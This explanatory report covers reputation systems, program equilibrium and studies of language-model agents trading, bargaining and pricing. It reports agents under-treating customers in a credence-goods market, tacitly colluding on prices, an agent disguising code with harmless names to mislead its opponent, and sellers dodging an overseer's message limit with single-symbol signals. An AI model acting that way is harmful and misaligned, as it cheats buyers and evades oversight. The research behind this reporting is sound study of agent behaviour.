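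In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random, some leave each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but players can take a new name whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay dues", meaning that they accept worse treatment from established players until they have a record of cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population in which players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the dues make the average payoff about 5% lower than under full cooperation.

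In a large market, a rule of distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would keep them under suspicion almost all the time, because somebody will make a mistake in nearly every round. Online traders of cards for the game Magic used a simpler form of dues. When two strangers agreed to a swap, the one without an established reputation had to send a card first.

An entry fee could replace dues, and it need not waste anything if someone else receives the money. But a single fee may not suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money is worth one hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, and the average player stays for ten rounds. Cheating gains a player 1, so the fee would have to be about 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player would gain only about 10 from all her trades, so she would stay away.

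Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that a person can obtain only once in each market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so the signature appears on the letter. The applicant can then trade without revealing her real name, but she cannot get a second certificate after cheating. The intermediary could still guess who she is if she starts using the pseudonym immediately, so she should wait for a random length of time first.

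### Who an AI agent's name belongs to

AI agents make it easier to escape a bad reputation because software can be copied and restarted under a new name. A permanent identifier for each copy would achieve little if the owner could start another. When an agent acts for someone else, it makes more sense to attach its trading record to the customer or firm that receives the gain and can bear the penalty.

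Some of the shopping systems of late 2026 partly link an agent to the customer it acts for. Walmart's planned agent profiles, for example, belong to the customer's account. How much this deters misconduct depends on whether the customer can add another agent or open another account. Shops cannot see the real card behind a payment from OpenAI's wallet, but the card network can, so the network is better placed to recognise a customer who repeatedly causes trouble.

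Agents that make tiny payments on blockchains have less protection, because anyone can create a new address almost for free. Each theft is worth little, but an agent can repeat it thousands of times. Buyers could require new sellers to deliver first or to post a deposit they lose if they cheat. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit, unlike an ordinary entry fee, needs some authority to decide when a trader has misbehaved.

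When a firm bans outside agents, as Amazon did with Meta's shopping agent, the ban also protects against cheats that return under new names, whatever the firm's reasons for it. But it blocks any useful trade the agents might have brought.

A once-only identifier would be hard to apply to an AI system that traded for itself. The intermediary would have to decide whether a thousand copies counted as one trader or a thousand. If each copy got its own certificate, new names would again be easy to get. If all the copies shared one, a breach by any of them would damage the reputation of the rest, which would give them a reason to police one another.

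### Promises written in code

Reputation offers little protection against a trader who expects no further deals. Software could make a credible promise even then, because the other party can read its code beforehand. A person can promise to deliver if she is paid, but nobody can inspect her intentions, and she may change her mind once she has the money.

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's text before choosing a move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by changing only her own. In a later paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) traced the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

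Suppose the buyer and the seller in a single round of the goods game both submit a program that performs if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. The two programs match, so the buyer pays, the seller delivers, and each gets 3. If the buyer submits any other program, the seller's program refuses, and the buyer gets at most 1. The same is true for the seller, so neither gains by changing programs, and honest trade is an equilibrium even without future rounds.

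The players still have to settle on these programs. If both submit programs that always refuse, neither gains by switching alone. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for single-round games, under which any outcome that gives each player at least what she can secure for herself can be an equilibrium. Readable programs can therefore support very unequal bargains, just as repeated dealing can.

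The matching rule is also fragile. An extra space in one program makes both refuse, even if they would otherwise behave identically. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that does not need an exact match. With a small probability, say 1%, it keeps its side of the deal without looking at the opponent's program. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act towards it and does the same.

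The 1% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends in a decision to perform, which each program copies, so both perform. A player who submits a program that always refuses gets an average of 1.04 in the goods game against one of them. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

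### Language models in open-source games

Until recently, people wrote most of the programs that researchers studied. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names. It still scored 84% when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices. The test did not measure whether a strategy would punish cheating, so a program that anyone could exploit counted as cooperative, just as tit-for-tat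 did.

In the main experiment, agents built on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote programs to play against each other for the same payoffs as in the goods game. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, after which the agents saw the results and each other's code and could rewrite their own. This cycle ran ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and a third group that they could use deception.

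Every type of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive and purely score-maximising agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

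Cooperative agents did worse in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains one point for any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour. In the simulated population for this game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

These results only weakly support the idea that readable code can produce honesty in a single deal. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved toward simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves, much like tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. Each agent also had to consider at most one strategy besides its own, whereas a market has many participants.

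In a smaller, more direct test of code reading, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents built on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperated with similar programs. The agents could not coordinate beforehand, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over twenty-round games. This shows that the programs did not need to match exactly, but the idea of looking for similarity came from the agents' instructions.

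### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Tennenholtz's model assumes that the programs run on a shared computing device. In the experiments, the researchers ran the agents' programs themselves. A seller in an ordinary market could show the buyer one program and run another on her own computer, so showing the program would bind her no more than a spoken promise would.

A third party whom both sides trust could run the programs instead. On a blockchain, many computers run a published program and check the result, so a buyer can verify that a payment will follow the stated rules. But the program has no direct way to check whether a parcel has arrived or whether the goods are in good condition. Someone has to report this, and that person may lie.

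Even the right code can mislead its reader. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move. Its instructions were to reuse familiar parts of the opponent's code, give the prediction steps harmless names and call the program a slightly improved version of a simple strategy. A reader who trusted the names and descriptions could have misjudged the program even with its complete code. Formal proofs about what a program will do could help, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test them.

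An agent built on a language model is harder still to inspect, because its choices depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. The agent can let a short, readable program make a decision, but the promise then covers only what that program controls. For example, an agent could use a program that pays the seller as promised and still steal the seller's customer list.

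## How AI agents behave when they trade and bargain repeatedly

Repeated dealing, shared records and binding promises can each make honesty the more profitable choice, but an AI agent still has to recognise this and act on it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether agents built on language models do. Most experiments were small games played for points, in which the researchers knew exactly what each choice was worth.

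### Which arrangements produced cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that can make cooperation rational. It used six models, all from 2025 or earlier, each told to maximise its own points.

The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price also takes $2 from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits them all.

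When the models played these games once, the newer ones almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds.

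The other two arrangements worked in a game played only once. In one, players could let a mediator decide for them according to a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. In the other, they could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

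The table shows each model's average payoff across the four games when it played with the whole group. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 under contracts because contracts move points between players.

| Model | Single play | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
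| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Contracts worked best on average, followed by mediators. In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation with fairly simple strategies, so the differences in results reflect how the models played. GPT-4o did badly with mediators partly because it sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, although its score there has a wide margin of error. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages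 are more reliable than individual models' scores.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. The average score rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediators and contracts. Without any of them, it fell to 0.02. So competition between agents can favour or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules. But the simulation included only these six models, and a new agent built to exploit them might have done better.

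The contract results also depend on enforcement. The experiment's software always transferred the points as agreed, so the results show that models can design and accept a good penalty, but not that a model would give up the points voluntarily.

### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

Reputation performed poorly because the models did little to reward good behaviour. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, as the theory of community punishment suggests. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

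Tewolde and colleagues also tested a fuller record that included what the partner's earlier partners had done. This could help a model distinguish a cheat from a trader punishing a cheat. With the fuller record, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. The margins of error overlap, so the extra information may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped.

The models also responded oddly to the chance of playing again. When the researchers varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed. With changing partners, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

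The steady cooperation between fixed partners is easier to defend, because with these payoffs cooperation is risk dominant once δ reaches 2/3, and every value tested was higher. A more revealing test would include values of δ below 1/2, where steady cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

### A market in which the seller knows more than the buyer

A car owner often cannot tell whether her car needs a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. Economists call services like car repair credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what she needs. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

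In each round, every buyer has either a major or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers know which. The major treatment costs a seller 6 and solves both problems. The minor treatment costs 2 and solves only the minor one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment. In the basic version, they can give the minor treatment and charge for the major one.

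In a one-round market, buyers stayed out unless the researchers had told sellers to maximise the joint payoff of seller and buyer. Over 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and most buyers entered. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, almost every buyer traded from the fourth round on, but these sellers still gave the minor treatment to almost every buyer with a major problem.

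The table compares the 16-round markets with an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, which tested people under nearly the same rules. Each percentage is the share of major problems that got the minor treatment.

| Sellers | Buyers cannot tell sellers apart | Buyers can recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
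| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Repeated dealing encourages honesty when sellers who cheat lose later trade, but these buyers did not impose that loss. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could tell that she had received the wrong treatment, and if she could recognise the seller, she could avoid that seller in the next round. Instead, the buyers chose mostly on price, so sellers who cheated kept attracting customers. If cheating does not reduce a seller's future business, even a very patient seller gains nothing by being honest.

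The buyers' attention to price also made honest service unprofitable. When sellers pursued their own payoff, buyers paid about 4 on average. At that price, a seller loses 2 by giving the major treatment and makes 2 by giving the minor one. A seller needs a price of at least 6 to treat a major problem without a loss, so buyers should have taken a lower price as a warning. If a seller always gives the minor treatment, a buyer who pays 4 gains 1 on average, less than the 1.6 she would get by not buying.

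This is evidence against the simple claim that repetition makes honesty profitable, but not against the folk theorem. The agents knew that the market would end after 16 rounds, so by backward induction, self-interested sellers should cheat throughout. Each buyer also knew only their own history with a seller, and buyers did not warn one another. Still, human sellers under-treated and overcharged less when buyers could recognise them, while being recognisable had a small and inconsistent effect on the AI sellers.

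Recognising sellers also had an inconsistent effect on buyers' income. When sellers pursued their own payoff, the four buyers together earned $55 over 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying away. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised buyers' income from $103 to $184.

These income figures are harder to trust than the fraud rates. If every seller gives only the minor treatment, the market should earn at most 12 per round on average, but one group in which every seller did this earned about 15. Some groups of buyers may have drawn more minor problems than others.

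The sellers' instructions mattered far more than repetition. A sentence telling sellers to care only about fairness or joint payoff nearly eliminated under-treatment. However, the sellers who maximised joint payoff charged so little that they lost money, which a real business could not keep doing.

Erlei and Meub also tested two legal remedies. When sellers were liable for solving the problem, every buyer entered the market, even if the market lasted only one round, although self-interested sellers still overcharged. A rule that let buyers verify which treatment they had received did much less.

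In theory, verification works because a seller can charge 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. She then earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. The AI buyers did not look for such prices, and verification often reduced total income, whereas it raised total income in the experiment on people.

### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

The contracts in CoopEval governed a single choice. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task, CT-Bench, in which a player may have to help first and wait for help in return. Two players cross a board of 16 squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing otherwise.

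In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but nothing enforces these promises. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4, each playing against a copy of itself. On average, players failed to honour 32% of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

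The models struggled most on the 40 asymmetric boards, where one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs help. Alone, the stronger player can score 70 and the weaker one gets 0. If both reach the goal by the shortest route, their scores total 140. Where the board allows it, the stronger player can pay for one of the weaker player's steps and the weaker player can pay for three of the stronger player's. They then score 80 and 60, so both gain. Without a contract, no model achieved an outcome on any asymmetric board that left both players better off than they would have been alone.

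The most successful contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and software transferred the chips automatically. Across all boards, it raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On asymmetric boards, it increased the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. On those boards, 49% of these contracts had both players pay for the same number of squares, although the stronger player needed no help.

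A party that gains nothing from a deal has little reason to protect it, so contracts that help only the weaker side are a poor basis for peace. Another type of contract let players promise each other up to 20 of their points for finishing, and the stronger side could sometimes do better under it. On asymmetric boards, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained a net 7.4 points on average. But in 39% of cases, only one player was promised anything.

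Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts written in ordinary language, with another model judging which moves they covered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 46% of the time with these written contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. The written contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but players usually needed further help with either kind. Players with written contracts proposed about half as many further deals, and often refused deals because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

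Most models played each board only once under each type of contract, and no pair carried a reputation from one game to the next. Both players were the same model, so the stronger player's only advantage was a better starting position. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a much more capable AI system would bargain with a weaker one.

### How much the rules of a market matter

Agents can also miss gains from trade when nobody can cheat. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four buyers and four sellers under five sets of market rules, keeping the goods, values and costs the same. The agents were built on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market ran for five periods, and the best possible set of trades in a period was worth 120 points.

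Agents realised 88.6% of this value when they all submitted sealed prices and a program matched them. When the program paired them at random and each side named one price, they realised 56.4%. Some of this loss was unavoidable because a random pair may have nothing to gain from trading, but random pairs would still have realised about 84% if every pair that could gain had reached a deal. Most of the loss therefore came from agents who asked too much or offered too little.

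The rules also determined how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers got 84% when sellers posted the prices and 14% when buyers posted them. A model that did well under one set of rules could do badly under another. Gemini realised all the available value in the sealed-price market but only 35% when traders arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers.

Failed bargains make peace harder to sustain, because agents that miss half the gains from trade have less to lose when the relationship ends.

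Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) covers more of the buying process. In this simulated market, customers' agents search for businesses, make inquiries, negotiate and complete purchases. Researchers can use it to measure how much better the market works with agents than without them, and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. The first experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may not have the same weaknesses.

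### Whether better reasoning leads to equilibrium

Some of the best-known results on repeated two-player games also come from older models. Kang cites *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which models sometimes cooperated, but stopped after seemingly small changes to the instructions or with a different opponent. Akata and colleagues also tried having the model predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. Tewolde and colleagues report that another study of older models, by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, found that they forgave defection more readily than people do.

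Kang found that agents that reason about their partner's whole strategy eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. An agent in his model starts with a list of strategies its partner might be following and assigns a probability to each. After every round, it updates these probabilities to fit what the partner did. It then picks one strategy at random, according to the probabilities, and plays the best long-term reply to it.

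An agent that acts on a single guess has a small expected loss when it is nearly sure of one strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most the chance that two independent guesses would differ. That chance is 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the probability the agent gives each strategy on its list. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10% therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.02.

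The result relies on strong assumptions. The game must continue forever, and every agent must see everyone's past actions. The partner's true strategy must be among those the agent considers possible, and play must eventually reveal it, or at least rule out every strategy that would call for a different plan. All the agents must reason this way. The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

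Many markets would violate at least one of these conditions. A buyer in the credence goods market does not see whether she needs the major treatment, so she cannot always tell whether the seller was honest. A new trading agent may use a strategy that nobody has listed. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a relationship lasts five rounds on average and may end before either side has learned much.

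Kang tested the idea by having a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play against itself in five repeated games, and reports that the results match the theory. The model named the strategy its partner seemed to be following, and planning software then simulated a fixed set of replies and chose the one that scored best. A model simply asked to trade, without this software, may behave differently.

### What the experiments can and cannot show

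The models' behaviour depended heavily on the goals the researchers gave them. CoopEval instructed models to maximise points, so it tests whether selfish agents can cooperate and gives little evidence of how selfish they would be without that instruction. In a real market, the person or firm that the agent acts for gives the instructions. A repair firm that profits from overcharging has little reason to tell its agent to treat customers fairly.

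Chupilkin acknowledges that the agents also had no money at risk and no training for markets, and warns against reading the figures as stable facts about language models. A model that scores badly loses nothing it could have used later. An AI system that held resources for its own goals might protect them more carefully, or might be more tempted to cheat.

A model may also cooperate out of a habit learned in training, even when cooperation is a bad choice. Because GPT-4o cooperated in single plays, it scored −0.13, below the 0 it would have got if everyone had defected. Such a habit may be welcome, but it is not evidence that peace was profitable, and further training could remove it.

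A more informative test is to change only the incentives and see whether behaviour changes. CoopEval did this, and models that defected when they played a game once cooperated under contracts. Most of the models' explanations also referred to self-interest. However, Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify these explanations, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

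The small number of agents is another limit. Lee and colleagues argue that two or three agents negotiating prices cannot show what happens in a large society of agents, where groups form and opinions spread. They think no existing system counts as such a society.

Agents in these games could break promises, overcharge or refuse to deal, but they could not disable one another, so every partner survived to the next round. The experiments therefore offer some evidence about when agents honour their deals, but they do not test whether the prospect of future trade would deter a decisive attack.

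## When agents cooperate at the expense of others

Two shops that compete for the same customers also interact repeatedly. Each could win customers by cutting its price, but its rival would probably respond by cutting its own. If both care enough about later profits, they may keep prices high for the same reason that a buyer and a seller keep their promises. Economists call this collusion, meaning cooperation between sellers or bidders that raises their profits at the expense of those they trade with. It is tacit if the sellers never discuss it and only respond to each other's behaviour.

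### How two sellers can keep prices high

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. In every round, each seller decides how many units to sell, and the price is 15 minus the total number of units. Economists call a game in which sellers choose quantities a Cournot game.

| | Units sold by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 5 and 5 | 5 | 25 and 25 |
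| **Both hold back** | 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 and 28.1 |
| **One undercuts** | 5.625 and 3.75 | 5.625 | 31.6 and 21.1 |

The competitive outcome is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Sellers earn the highest joint profit when they limit output, but each could then earn more by selling extra units, even though this lowers the price.

If any undercutting leads to permanent competition, the threshold formula for honest trade also applies here. Undercutting brings 31.64 once, holding back brings 28.125 per round, and competing brings 25. High prices therefore last if

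δ ≥ (31.64 − 28.125)/(31.64 − 25) = 9/17, or about 0.53

This is barely more patience than the goods game requires. By holding back, the sellers together gain 6.25 in profit per round. The buyers' surplus, which is the value of what they buy minus what they pay, falls by about 21.9, or 3.5 for each unit the sellers gain.

Frequent dealing and quick detection help colluding sellers just as they help honest traders.

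### Evidence from earlier pricing software

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two programs set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of what each will earn in the long run. They could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

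In a review of the field in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) reports that other researchers found such prices can also appear when programs stop experimenting too soon. But Lee also cites evidence from real markets, in a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two firms competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

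Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They told the models to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination. The models raised prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans mentioned the goal of avoiding price wars.

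### Language models as sellers in 2026

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game with the same payoffs as the example above. Both agents started at the competitive output of 5 units. One cut back to 4 in the second round, the other soon followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75.

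The researchers then made one agent's opponent sell 5.625 units. The agent responded by selling 5, but went back to 3.75 after the opponent cut its sales to 2.5. Cooperation also faded as the end approached, much as it does among people, with one agent selling 4.5 units in the ninth round and 5.25 in the last.

However, these agents' instructions probably helped them collude. Yao and colleagues' sample prompt for cooperative play, written for a different game, explains how both sides gain by holding back, and tells the agent to signal that it wants to cooperate and to punish exploitation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled on the competitive outcome. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a collusive plan than that they would think of one.

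Lee's instructions contained no such hints. He put four sellers in a market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the most profitable joint price was 2.05. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
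| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers charged the most but earned less than they would have by competing, because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. These prices hurt both buyers and sellers, so a high price alone does not prove that sellers are cooperating.

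Even the more profitable markets did not quite fit the theory. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers cut their prices only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers 18%. High prices seem to have lasted partly because the models stopped reacting to undercutting, which lets rivals exploit them. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less than Gemini and took a larger share of the profit.

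The way a firm sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs eventually bring prices close to cost there, though some need millions of rounds. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. When they saw only a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds, prices moved toward the competitive level. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

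### Collusion in auctions

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran 30-round auctions with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

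When sellers could send each other messages, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but the margins of error overlap. The sellers' total profit was about $451 with messages and $613 without, although the $613 figure is very uncertain.

The effect was much larger when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy profit margins. The average price rose to $96.26, but total profit was only about $378, which implies that the sellers completed roughly 23 of 150 possible trades. The high prices hurt both buyers and sellers, since most of the gains from trade disappeared.

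### Written bans and real penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested rules against another kind of collusion, in which sellers divide a market between them. Two language-model sellers could each make two products. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that sellers in this kind of market tended to specialise, each leaving one product largely to the other.

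Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of markets with no rule and in 44% of those where the instructions contained a written ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It occurred in 6% of markets where a program monitored the market and imposed penalties. After a warning, the program could take 35% of a seller's profit for the round, then 75% and 100% for repeated violations. It could also suspend a seller from the market.

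The penalties clearly changed what the sellers did, but how much buyers gained is less clear. The study measured collusion by how far sellers specialised and how concentrated sales became, and the program checked for the same signs. A seller could therefore avoid fines by making some of each product, without necessarily lowering prices.

Written bans may sometimes help. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, the same model colluded more with the written ban than without it. A ban without penalties therefore seems unreliable, since its effect may depend on the wording and the market.

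Weak penalties can also fail, because enforcement deters collusion only when sellers would lose more from it than they expect to gain by colluding. Agrawal and colleagues added an overseer that read the sellers' messages and threatened to revoke their licences, but the only penalty it imposed was to limit messages to five characters. Some sellers then used single symbols to signal their pricing plans. The overseer reduced the average price to $86.24 in the ordinary auction. When the chief executive also threatened to decommission unprofitable sellers, however, the price was $96.16, almost the same as without an overseer.

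### Would high prices survive in a real market?

Collusion in a simulation might not last in a market with more sellers, new competitors and well-informed buyers. In theory, more sellers make collusion harder to sustain because each has a smaller share of the joint profit to protect and more customers to win by undercutting. The table compares the δ needed for collusion in the Cournot example with how far prices rose above the competitive level in Keppo and colleagues' experiments with patient sellers built on a DeepSeek model.

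| Sellers | δ needed in the Cournot example | Price rise in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 3% |

Prices were highest with three sellers and fell sharply with more. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the percentages appear to be measured against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, regardless of how many sellers there were. In one sample run, four sellers charged about $1.63, which is 11% above $1.47. But Lee, who seems to use the same demand formula, calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers, and $1.63 is about 22% above that. Lee also found that four sellers can keep prices high if they all use Claude or all use Gemini.

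Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets, the price rise fell from 22% to 10% when one seller gave no weight to future rounds, and to 7% when one could not see the other's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached stable collusion. But a large model and a smaller one from the same family still raised prices by 21%. In Lee's experiment, mixing Gemini and Claude produced more collusion than using either model alone, so mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion.

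None of these experiments let a new seller enter the market. In the Cournot example, a newcomer that joined while the first two were holding back output could earn about 14.1 in its first round, compared with 6.25 if they were competing. If all three then colluded, each would earn 18.75. The first two would have earned more by competing, at 25 each, if that had kept the newcomer out. High prices are therefore hardest to sustain where entry is cheap, unless something else deters new sellers.

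Informed buyers offer limited protection against collusion. Suppose there are two sellers and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one round, after which competition drives both profits to zero. Undercutting therefore gains the seller one round's collusive profit but loses it the same amount in every later round, so a δ of only 1/2 is enough to sustain collusion. Buyers in Bichler and colleagues' markets also chose the cheapest seller, and some language models still kept prices high.

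In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, buyers made very high asking prices unprofitable by refusing to pay them, but they also missed purchases they would have valued.

### What competition law covers

Competition law generally requires an agreement between competitors, as Lee notes, so it may not apply to AI agents that independently learn to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior official at the US Department of Justice warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". But American courts and legislators dealt mainly with software that several competitors share.

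In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels' separate agreements to license the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on the sharing of confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents and could train its software on that data only once it was at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends.

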